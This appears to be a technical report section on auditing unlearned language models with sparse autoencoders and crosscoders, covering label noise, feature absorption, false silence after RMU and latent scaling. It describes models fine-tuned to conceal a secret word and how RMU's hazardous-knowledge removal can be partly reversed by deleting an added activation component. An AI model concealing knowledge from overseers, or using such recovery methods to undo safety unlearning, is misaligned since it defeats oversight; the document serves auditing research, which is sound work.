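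The scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models, varying one step of the procedure at a time. When they drew a new random sample of activating passages, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores on Pythia-160M and 7% on the larger Apertus-8B. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw had no reliable overlap with the top ten on another. This noise is not visible in average scores. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text.

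Rewording the labels had much less effect, with shares of 0.82 and 0.93 for detection. The scorer's randomness may not matter much either. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) rescored labels on identical text, and the new predicted activations had a correlation of at least 0.995 with the first set. The choice of passages seems to be the main source of noise, so an auditor who keeps only features with a high published score is partly selecting for a lucky choice of passages.

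### What the strongest examples leave out

Many labels are based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared these with labels based on passages from the whole range of activations. Labels from the strongest passages were more specific and better at ruling out text that didn't activate the feature, but they often failed to predict weak activations. Labels from the whole range were sometimes too broad to be informative.

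Suppose a feature's 40 strongest passages are all about smallpox and anthrax, while its weak activations fall on crop blight, food poisoning and hospital staffing. A language model given only the strongest passages will probably label the feature "dangerous pathogens". If the feature's average activation on forget-set text falls from 10 to 2 after unlearning, its persistence is 0.2. In the original model, an activation of 2 was typical of text about hospital staffing, so the remaining activation may only reflect that the text is vaguely medical. An auditor who relies on the label may instead conclude that some hazardous knowledge remains.

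There is some evidence that a feature's activation strength carries information about the subject of a text. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) plotted the activations of individual features on news about world affairs, sport, business and science. Some features fired at clearly different strengths for each subject, while others fired at nearly the same strength for several. An auditor can therefore write a second label for a feature, using passages that activated it in the original model about as strongly as forget-set text activates it after unlearning.

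### Words, topics and facts

Even if a label predicts activations well at every strength, it may not identify what the feature responds to. A feature labelled "pathogens" could respond to certain words, to the topic of infectious disease, or to a particular fact. The table shows how an ideal feature of each kind would respond to four test sentences. The fact used here, that the smallpox vaccine contains vaccinia virus, is a harmless stand-in for a hazardous one.

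| Test sentence | Word feature ("virus", "viral") | Topic feature (infectious disease) | Fact feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video went viral overnight. | fires | silent | silent |
| Forty villagers had a fever and a rash, so the clinic turned visitors away. | silent | fires | silent |
| The smallpox vaccine contains live vaccinia virus. | fires | fires | fires |
| The smallpox vaccine contains live measles virus. | fires | fires | silent |

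Auditors are looking for knowledge of the fact. A model never trained on hazardous papers would still learn the word and the topic from newspapers and encyclopedias, so both features should remain active after successful unlearning. High persistence in a word or topic feature is therefore weak evidence of residual knowledge. Where a retain-only model exists, auditors can use it to estimate how much of this activity to expect.

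Finding a fact feature is harder than the table suggests. A feature that fires on the third sentence but not the fourth may only be responding to the familiar pairing of "smallpox" and "vaccinia". Much of what a model has learned is stored in its weights and affects the activations only when a prompt makes it relevant. An auditor might do better to ask the model a question and check whether a feature for the answer fires before the answer appears in the text.

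*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines whether "reasoning" features respond to reasoning or to the words that accompany it. Researchers often look for these features by comparing answers that include step-by-step reasoning with answers that don't, but step-by-step answers also contain more words like "Wait" and "But". The test was to insert a few of a feature's typical tokens into text without reasoning and see whether the feature fired. The results suggest that SAEs can favour simple patterns that accompany reasoning, rather than the reasoning itself.

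Untrained models are a more extreme case because they have no knowledge. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B label them and score the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter model they overlapped.

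The likely explanation is that even a random network preserves some of the structure in the text. Each token enters the network as a fixed vector, so a feature can detect the word "virus" from that vector alone, and "the word virus" is then an accurate label. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

Features from trained models may still be meaningful despite this result. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of random models. They also cite two studies with contrary results. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and a 2024 study of chess-playing models found that SAEs extracted much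 more meaningful structure from trained ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where useful concepts are rare and often coincide with particular words. They also found a clearer gap between trained and random models when they tested their smallest models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. The labels for these SAEs' features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. One variant let each decoder direction turn by up to 37 degrees during training, so it was less random than it sounds. Still, a high label score is not enough to show that a feature reflects something the language model learned.

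Scores based on a feature's effects may be more informative. When Paulo and colleagues activated features and scored descriptions of how the model's output changed, real SAEs did better than randomly initialised ones.

### When a general feature stays silent

An auditor may want to monitor a single "virus" feature, but a larger dictionary may split the concept into narrower features, such as "respiratory viruses" and "plant viruses". The auditor can handle this by finding the narrower features and adding up their activations. Absorption is a more serious problem. It occurs when a general feature seems to cover a concept but does not activate on some cases because a more specific feature activates instead.

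A small example shows why training produces absorption. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be a unit vector for "virus" and $\mathbf{e}$ a perpendicular unit vector for whatever is specific to Ebola. The model's activation is $\mathbf{v}$ on text about other viruses and $\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{e}$ on text about Ebola. A dictionary with the directions $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ needs two active features to rebuild the Ebola activation, and their activations add up to 2. But suppose the second feature has the direction $(\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{e})/\sqrt2$, and the encoder computes

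$$f_{\text{virus}}=\operatorname{ReLU}\big((\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{e})\cdot\mathbf{x}\big),\qquad f_{\text{Ebola}}=\sqrt2\,\operatorname{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

On Ebola text, $f_{\text{virus}}=0$ and $f_{\text{Ebola}}=\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The reconstruction is still perfect, but it uses one active feature instead of two and has a lower total activation. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the second dictionary, in which the general virus feature never fires on Ebola text.

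Absorption can mislead an audit in two ways. If unlearning removed the model's knowledge of every virus except Ebola, the general feature would stop activating, and an auditor who watched only that feature would report complete success. If unlearning instead removed only the Ebola component, Ebola text would give the activation $\mathbf{v}$, and the general feature would rise from 0 to 1 on that text. The model would appear to have gained knowledge of viruses when it had lost what it knew about Ebola.

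Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered the effect in *A is for Absorption* by studying spelling, where the correct answer is always known. In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 fires on words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its activations that are on S words) and recall (the share of S words on which it fires), was 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead.

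Feature 1085's decoder direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's, but feature 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction in total. When Chanin and colleagues switched off feature 1085, the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" fell far more than when they switched off any other feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. It also occurred in a toy model with four features when one feature could fire only if another did. Karvonen and colleagues found the least absorption in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once, from small to large.

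Gaps in recall also occur outside the special case of spelling. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million features. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 passages that activated it, asked the model for ten similar passages, and checked whether the feature fired on those too. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

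Human judges rated 79 per cent of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of those that activated it, so the quality of the passages does not explain the failures. Only about 6 per cent of well-labelled features were this unreliable, but Tian and colleagues first had to exclude most of the dictionary, including features that fired too rarely to test. Features for hazardous topics are also likely to fire rarely.

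### A different seed gives a different dictionary

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If SAEs recovered the model's true features, changing the seed would make little difference. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order with different seeds. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the average similarity as high as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

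Dictionaries for Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42 per cent of their features, while those for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each, shared only 30 per cent. Among nine Pythia-160M dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

A feature with a good label may not reappear in another dictionary. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10, and that feature's label described single characters inside longer words.

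The overlap depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies had reported more than 90 per cent overlap for small ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2. These figures don't carry over directly to Gemma Scope, whose SAEs use JumpReLU. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat a missing feature as evidence about the model. An auditor who can't find a feature for a dangerous technique might have found one in an SAE from another training run.

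Several dictionaries can also miss the same features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. Three of the four types of SAE they trained recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Specialised hazardous facts are rare in ordinary training text, so dictionaries may be least reliable for the knowledge an auditor is looking for.

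### A secret word that features helped reveal

Despite these problems, features can sometimes reveal what a model is concealing. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy learned to give hints about its own secret word, such as "smile", without saying the word or confirming a correct guess. The word never appeared in the fine-tuning data or the prompt, so the model had to work it out from example hints.

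Cywiński and colleagues used ten prompts to ask each model for hints and read the activations at layer 32 while it replied. They used a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,000 features, averaged each feature's activation over the reply, and matched the strongest features to words. For comparison, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer to get a probability for every next token. They averaged those probabilities over the reply and excluded words the model wrote.

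| Method | Models whose word it found on at least one of 10 prompts | Correct over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, strongest feature | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, five strongest features | 55% | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model into revealing the word | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

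SAE features revealed the word more often than trick prompts did, but they were no better than the much simpler logit lens. With five candidates, the SAE succeeded for 11 of the 20 models and the logit lens for 15. Cywiński and colleagues point out that the logit lens is naturally suited to single-token secrets, and suggest that SAEs might adapt better to more complex ones. The five-candidate success rates are also generous, since ten prompts can produce up to 50 different guesses for each model.

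The design's advantage over ordinary labelling is that a "smile" feature can't be responding to the secret word itself, because the model never writes it. However, another language model could usually guess the word from the hints alone, so the feature might fire because the hints describe smiling, even in a model without the secret.

Unlearning is also a harder case, because an unlearned model that writes a wrong answer about virology may not use its residual knowledge at all, whereas a model that gives hints has to keep using the secret. The study shows that features can expose hidden information a model is using, but not that they can find stored information it isn't using.

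### Checking a label before an audit

An auditor should measure a feature's precision and recall on new text about the forgotten topic, using the original model. The auditor, not the model that wrote the labels, should decide which passages belong to the topic. Recall should be measured separately for each important subtopic, because an average can hide absorption. A virus feature that fires on 95 per cent of passages about viruses might still miss every passage about Ebola. If recall is low for a subtopic, the auditor can look for a more specific feature that fires instead and add it to the list.

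Precision depends on the comparison text, just as selection depends on the retain set. Suppose a "virus" feature fires on 150 of 200 virology passages and on only 2 of 200 random web pages. Its precision is 150/152, or about 99 per cent. If the web pages are replaced with 200 passages on near-miss topics, such as bacterial infections, plant diseases and computer viruses, the feature might fire on 90, which would lower its precision to 150/240, or 62.5 per cent.

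Closely related categories often share features. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 features with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. In a dictionary of 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, about 18 per cent of the features that appeared on any list appeared on all four. The overlap was 38 per cent for the model's own neurons and below 18 per cent for a dictionary of 65,000 features. The overlap between dictionary features is still considerable, and a test against unrelated text could easily miss it.

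Near-miss passages can also help an auditor tell whether a feature responds to words, topics or facts. The auditor can use the forgotten topic's vocabulary in unrelated sentences, describe the topic without its usual vocabulary, and write pairs of true and false statements that differ by one word. If the feature fires equally on the true and false statements, the auditor should label it a topic feature and not count its persistence as evidence of hazardous knowledge. If it fires only on the true ones, the auditor still needs a causal test to show that the model uses it to answer questions.

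The last check is to repeat the audit with a second dictionary trained from a different seed. Two Gemma Scope dictionaries may not be independent enough because, according to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used the same seed for the whole collection. Training another dictionary for one layer of a small model is feasible. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

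The auditor should select and check features in the second dictionary from scratch, because many features from the first will have no counterpart. The two lists can differ, but they should lead to similar conclusions about the topic. If average persistence is 0.1 with one dictionary and 0.6 with the other, the auditor should report both figures and look for the passages where the two dictionaries give different results.

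## Reading an unlearned model with a dictionary made for the original

After choosing features and checking their labels, the auditor has to read them in the unlearned model, whose activations played no part in training the dictionary. There are three options:

- Reuse the original model's SAE. This costs almost nothing, and every feature keeps its number and label. But unlearning may have moved the activations to places where the encoder gives misleading values.
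- Train a new SAE on the unlearned model and match its features to the old ones. The new dictionary will fit the new activations, but the matching is unreliable.
- Train a crosscoder on both models. Each feature then has a direction in both, so the auditor doesn't need to match anything. But training can make a feature that both models share look exclusive to one of them.

Matching is unreliable because two SAEs can differ even when they are trained on the same model. As *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out, an SAE's features are specific to the activations used in its training, so an auditor can't use separate SAEs to tell which concepts two versions of a model share. Paulo and Belrose found a 42 per cent overlap between two SAEs for one model. At that rate, an auditor with 40 hazard features would find matches for only about 17 of them in a second SAE for the original model. Finding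 16 matches in the unlearned model's SAE would therefore be little evidence that unlearning removed the other 24. An auditor who uses this option needs a second SAE for the original model as a baseline.

A compromise is to start from the original SAE's weights and continue training on the unlearned model's activations. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes adapting Gemma Scope SAEs to a chat model this way. The features keep their numbers, but their directions can drift during training, so the auditor should check that the old labels still fit.

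### False silence

Reusing the original SAE can produce false silence, in which a feature reads zero even though the component it measures is still in the activation vector. A feature's raw projection is the value the encoder computes for it before TopK keeps only the $K$ largest values.

Suppose a TopK dictionary with $K=2$ has five perpendicular unit directions and no biases. On a sentence about a pathogen, the original model's raw projections are 3 for a hazard feature, 2 for "laboratory methods", 1 for "scientific prose" and 0 for two unrelated features. TopK keeps the 3 and the 2. Unlearning leaves the first three projections unchanged but raises the two unrelated ones to 10 and 8. TopK now keeps those two instead, so the hazard feature's activation is 0.

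| | Original model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw projection of the hazard feature | 3 | 3 |
| Hazard feature after TopK | 3 | 0 |
| Hazard feature after JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Length of the reconstruction error | 1 | 3.74 |
| Error as a share of squared length | 7.1% | 7.9% |

Persistence is 0, although the hazard component hasn't changed. The last row shows that relative reconstruction error can be misleading. Many researchers report the error as a share of the activation's squared length or variance, and by that measure the SAE works almost as well as before. This is because it reconstructs the added components, which are so large that losing everything else barely affects the ratio. The problem is visible in the absolute error, which has almost quadrupled.

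Real SAEs keep more than the two features in the example, so two additions would displace only the two weakest. But the example may understate the displacement a random vector causes, because such a vector doesn't line up with any single feature and TopK may use many places to approximate it. A rough estimate assumes 65,536 features whose encoder directions are unit vectors spread evenly over a space of 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between a random vector and one of these directions then has a standard deviation of 1/64. If the added vector has a length of 58, its raw projection is above 3 for about 32 features, enough to fill every place when $K=32$. If its length is 100, the projection is above 3 for about 1,800 features.

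A JumpReLU SAE avoids this competition because each feature has its own threshold. BatchTopK is an intermediate case. During training, it keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary by token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a range from one to more than 80. If the auditor replaces the batch competition with a fixed threshold after training, as researchers often do, additions no longer displace other features.

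However, a threshold creates the opposite problem, false activity. With the same dictionary, an added vector of length 100 and a threshold of 1, the vector alone would make about a quarter of all features fire, whatever their labels. The vector would also typically shift the hazard feature's raw projection of 3 up or down by 1.6. RMU pushes every forget-set token towards the same vector, so a given feature shifts by nearly the same amount on every token, and averaging over more text does not remove the shift. Random features of similar activity, the control described earlier for selection, would reveal the problem because they would shift just as much.

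An auditor can also correlate a feature's raw projections in the two models across forget-set tokens. If unlearning has added the same amount to every token's projection, the correlation stays at 1. If it has replaced every activation with one fixed vector, the projections no longer vary, so they no longer correlate with the original model's. The check distinguishes a hazard signal that has been masked from one that is no longer present at that layer.

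### What RMU adds to the activations

Evidence suggests that RMU mostly hides the signal. Arditi and Chughtai compared Zephyr-7B with its RMU-unlearned version on hazardous prompts. The two models' activations diverged sharply at the layer RMU targets, where the unlearned model's activations suddenly became much larger in norm. They think RMU detects a hazardous context and adds a large unrelated component to the activations, after which the model writes gibberish.

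Removing that component made the activations similar to the original model's again and most of the text coherent. Of the accuracy it had lost, the model regained about 71 per cent on WMDP's biology questions and about 45 per cent on the cybersecurity questions. RMU's objective rewards identical activations for all forget-set tokens, and if RMU had fully achieved it, removing the component would have recovered nothing.

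The rest of the lost accuracy did not return. Arditi and Chughtai suggest that RMU made some neurons that used to contribute hazardous knowledge produce the unrelated component instead, but their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive. RMU therefore seems to both suppress the knowledge and change the model more deeply, perhaps by removing part of that knowledge.

This flooding would naturally cause false silence, but that link is an inference because Arditi and Chughtai did not use an SAE. The toy example also suggests why a model might fail to use a component that is still there. Transformer layers rescale their input to a standard length before processing it. The hazard component is 80 per cent of the original vector's length but only 22 per cent of the unlearned vector's, so later layers receive a much weaker hazard signal.

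A 2026 replication extended the test to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.2 per cent on the biology questions before unlearning. Removing the corresponding component raised the RMU version's score from 28.0 to 53.9 per cent, recovering 57 per cent of the loss. The version made with a variant of RMU recovered 61 per cent. Removing random directions had no significant effect, and MMLU accuracy stayed flat, so the gains did not come from a general improvement in the model.

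The results for methods that train on output probabilities were less clear. One model unlearned with NPO recovered 64 per cent of its lost accuracy but wrote incoherent text, and one unlearned with IDK-AP recovered 19 per cent. Two others showed no confirmed recovery. The experimenter tried 16 settings for each of these four models and reported the best, which biases the results towards recovery.

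Accuracy also overstated how much knowledge came back. The experimenter read samples of the text behind answers that had changed after the intervention. Only 40 per cent of the samples from the RMU version and 47 per cent from its variant contained reasoning that supported the correct answer. Many of the others were self-contradictory. The samples were small, but they are a reason to treat 57 per cent as an upper estimate of the knowledge uncovered.

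### Do SAEs transfer to changed models?

Researchers often apply an SAE trained on a base model to a chat model fine-tuned from it, and this usually works well on average. The standard test replaces a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much the prediction loss rises. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), SAEs trained on the base model increased the chat model's loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did. One hypothesis in the paper is that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features, and that the new features it adds have little effect on predicting the next token.

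Before their unlearning experiments, Farrell and colleagues tested whether an SAE trained on the base model gemma-2-2b also works on its chat version. Over 409,000 tokens of web text, reconstruction with the SAE added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat version's. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, an increase of 0.86 means that the model assigns the correct next token a probability that is on average 2.4 times lower. The SAE transfers well in that the two increases are similar, but increases this large suggest that it discards much of what both models use.

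An SAE can also have a low average loss but poorly reconstruct the one direction an audit depends on. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* compares base SAEs with SAEs trained further on chat data. Their average losses were similar, but the cosine between a direction that controls refusal and its reconstruction was 0.98 for the chat SAE and 0.86 for the base SAE. This means that about 4 per cent of the chat SAE's reconstruction, measured by squared length, was perpendicular to the true direction, compared with 26 per cent for the base SAE. Hazardous knowledge is at least as specialised as refusal, so a hazard feature could transfer just as poorly without affecting the average loss.

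These studies also concern chat training, which, unlike RMU, isn't designed to disrupt activations. RMU's retain term keeps activations on ordinary text close to the original model's. A transfer test on ordinary web text would therefore give excellent results after RMU, but it wouldn't show whether the dictionary still works on text about the unlearned topic, which the audit is concerned with.

An auditor who reuses the original dictionary should publish the following alongside persistence, for both models and on forget-set text in particular:

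- The reconstruction error, both as an absolute length and as a share of the activation.
- The average length of the activations, since a jump suggests that unlearning has added a large component.
- Each watched feature's raw projection beside its sparse activation, with the correlation between the two models' raw projections.
- The same figures for random features that were about as active in the original model.

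If persistence is near zero while raw projections and their correlation remain high, the auditor has found false silence and shouldn't report removal. If all three are near zero, the features' signal is gone from that layer, although the model may hold the knowledge elsewhere. If the reconstruction error has grown several times over, the sparse readings are unreliable whatever their values.

### Crosscoders

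For each token, a crosscoder computes a single set of feature activations $f_j$ and uses them to rebuild both models' activation vectors, with a separate decoder direction for each model:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{orig}}=\mathbf{b}_{\text{orig}}+\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{orig}},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{unl}}=\mathbf{b}_{\text{unl}}+\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{unl}}.$$

Because both models share one activation, persistence can't be a ratio of activations here. The usual substitute compares the lengths of the two decoder directions:

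$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{unl}}\|-\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{orig}}\|}{\max\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{unl}}\|,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{orig}}\|\big)}\right).$$

A $\Delta_j$ of 0 means only the original model uses the feature, 0.5 means both models use it equally, and 1 means only the unlearned model uses it. If a hazard feature has length 1 in the original model and 0.2 in the unlearned one, $\Delta_j$ is 0.1.

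Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this measure can be badly wrong. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and looked at features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. For unlearning, the features of interest are at the other end of the scale, hazard features that seem to exist only in the original model, and the same two errors can occur there.

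The first error is complete shrinkage. Many crosscoders keep their activations sparse by adding a penalty to the loss, $\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{orig}}\|+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{unl}}\|\big)$. Suppose a hazard component has size $a$ in one of the models, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with size $s=f_j\|\mathbf{d}_j\|$. Training minimises $(a-s)^2+\lambda s$, which gives

$$s=\max\left(0,\ a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

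With $\lambda=1$, a component of size 3 in the original model shrinks to 2.5, but a component of 0.4 in the unlearned model shrinks to zero. The crosscoder then classifies the feature as exclusive to the original model, even though 13 per cent of the component remains in the unlearned model as part of the reconstruction error.

The other error is latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder represents a concept that both models use with two separate features, one for each model, instead of one shared feature. If each direction has length 1, the penalty is $2f$ in both cases, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. An auditor would see the original model's hazard feature disappear and might overlook the matching feature in the unlearned model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

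BatchTopK reduces both problems. It has no penalty that pushes a direction's length to zero, and it limits the number of active features, which discourages using two separate features where one shared feature would do. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model in the penalty-based crosscoder were not, whereas most of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder were.

### Latent scaling

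To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It measures how much of a feature's direction is in each model's actual activations, rather than in the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Adapted to unlearning, the method takes the feature's direction from the original model and finds the multiple of it that best fits each model $m$:

$$\beta_j^{m}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_t\big\|\beta f_j(t)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{orig}}-\mathbf{x}_m(t)\big\|_2^2=\frac{\sum_t f_j(t)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{orig}}\!\cdot\mathbf{x}_m(t)}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{orig}}\|_2^2\,\sum_t f_j(t)^2}.$$

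The ratio between the models is then

$$\nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{unl}}}{\beta_j^{\text{orig}}}=\frac{\sum_t f_j(t)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{orig}}\!\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{unl}}(t)}{\sum_t f_j(t)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{orig}}\!\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{orig}}(t)}.$$

A value near 1 means the component is as strong as before, and a value near 0 means it is gone. To find the cause of an error, the auditor can replace $\mathbf{x}_m$ with the crosscoder's reconstruction error or with its reconstruction. A high ratio for the error indicates complete shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction indicates latent decoupling. Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as exclusive to one model if the error ratio was below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

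$\nu_j$ is a form of persistence that uses projections instead of sparse activations and gives more weight to tokens where the feature fires strongly. It can therefore work with an ordinary SAE too, if the auditor takes $f_j$ from the original model. In the false-silence example, $\nu_j$ is 3/3, or 1, while ordinary persistence is 0. Minder and colleagues suggest testing latent scaling with other kinds of dictionary. Like raw projections, $\nu_j$ has the weakness that an added vector will change it if that vector happens to overlap with $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{orig}}$.

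A crosscoder's own activations are less suitable after RMU. Some crosscoders average the two models' raw projections and keep only the $K$ largest averages. In the toy example, the hazard feature averages 3. The original model lacks the added components, which lowers their averages, but they are still 5 and 4. With $K=2$, only the added components are kept, so the hazard feature has an activation of 0 on this token for both models, and latent scaling gives the token no weight.

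Crosscoders also fail to capture a lot of behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Adding all the features narrowed the gap in predictions by 78 per cent over the first nine tokens but by only 59 per cent over full replies. Swapping in the chat model's reconstruction error did slightly better over full replies. A crosscoder audit can therefore miss a change in behaviour that lies entirely in the error. According to Minder and colleagues, it also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different text. They left features exclusive to the base model largely unexplored.

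### MNEME

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies crosscoders to models after unlearning. Its method, MNEME, predicts side effects, such as a loss of chemistry knowledge after an attempt to remove hazardous biology knowledge. It does not detect hazardous knowledge that remains in the model.

They used RMU on Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Llama model with three billion parameters, which reduced WMDP accuracy to about 30 per cent. For each model, they then:

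1. Trained a BatchTopK crosscoder at layer 14 on about 200 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text.
2. Used decoder lengths to decide which features belonged to the original model, the unlearned model or both.
3. Had Llama 3.1 70B label the features, and reduced each label to a category of one or two words.
4. Matched the categories to the nearest MMLU subjects and compared them with the subjects in which the model's score had fallen.

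Some of the damage was severe. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on professional medicine fell from 74.6 to 25.7 per cent, about what guessing would give. In Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell from 53.0 to 25.9 per cent on virology and from 65.0 to 44.0 per cent on computer security.

The reported success rates are inconsistent. The abstract gives "up to 95%" accuracy. The results section gives 96% for the three-billion-parameter model, 98% for Zephyr-7B and 92% for Llama-3-8B, but the accompanying chart shows 88% for Zephyr-7B. For another experiment, on fine-tuning that makes a model misbehave, the introduction gives 50% and the results section 68.2%. Kassem and colleagues also claimed in the abstract of an earlier version that retraining could partly reverse side effects, but the published abstract omits this.

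The definition of accuracy is a bigger problem than the inconsistent numbers. Kassem and colleagues divide the number of damaged subjects that MNEME predicted by the number of subjects that were really damaged:

$$\text{Acc}=\frac{|\text{damaged}\cap\text{predicted}|}{|\text{damaged}|}.$$

This figure is recall, so a method that predicted damage in every subject would score 100 per cent. Choosing subjects at random scored 47 per cent. Kassem and colleagues don't report precision for the unlearning experiment, so it is unclear how many undamaged subjects MNEME also flagged. The list of damaged subjects may also contain noise. One of Zephyr-7B's ten largest drops was in college physics, from 50.0 to 47.1 per cent, which is about three answers on a test of roughly 100 questions.

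Even perfect prediction of damaged subjects would not show whether the model still stores what RMU tried to remove, because the score depends on MMLU. Kassem and colleagues found that decoder lengths fell as unlearning became stronger. They interpret this as features being "progressively suppressed or removed", but an auditor needs to know which of the two happened. MNEME also keeps a fixed number of features per input when it reads a model, so false silence could affect it.

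An auditor could adapt the pipeline by adding forget-set text to the crosscoder's training data and applying latent scaling to the hazard features. The forget-set text would probably be necessary, because Kassem and colleagues warn that general text is a poor guide to rare capabilities.

### Crosscoders for narrow changes

Unlearning a few facts changes much less than chat training does, and ordinary crosscoders are poor at finding small changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that a rare change contributes little to the total reconstruction error, so the limited number of active places goes to common features that both models share. Their version reserves 80 per cent of the dictionary for differences and adds a second loss. If $\mathbf{z}_\Delta$ holds the activations of the reserved features, and $D_{\text{orig}}$ and $D_{\text{unl}}$ are matrices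 of their decoder directions, the loss in the notation of unlearning is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\big\|(\mathbf{x}_{\text{unl}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{orig}})-(D_{\text{unl}}-D_{\text{orig}})\,\mathbf{z}_\Delta\big\|_2^2.$$

Shared features can't reduce this loss, so the reserved features have to capture what changed. The method found features that controlled the new behaviour in ten narrowly fine-tuned models, none of which had undergone unlearning. Some of these models had false facts implanted in them.

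The dedicated-feature crosscoder in Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides its dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features, and fixes each dedicated feature's direction in the other model at zero. In the paper's test with 2,048 artificial concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did. It also usually produced more false positives, including some shared concepts that it assigned to a single model.

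Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, because missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a harmless one. In an unlearning audit, reporting a false difference is worse than missing a real one. If a hazard feature that both models share ends up in the original model's dedicated set, the auditor will think unlearning removed it. An auditor should therefore test every hazard feature in that set with latent scaling before counting it as lost.

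The design may also be a poor match for unlearning in general. Jiralerspong and Bricken developed it for models with different architectures, whereas an unlearned model is a fine-tuned version of the original. In preliminary comparisons of a base model with its own fine-tuned version, they found "mirror features", apparently near-copies of one feature in each model's dedicated set.

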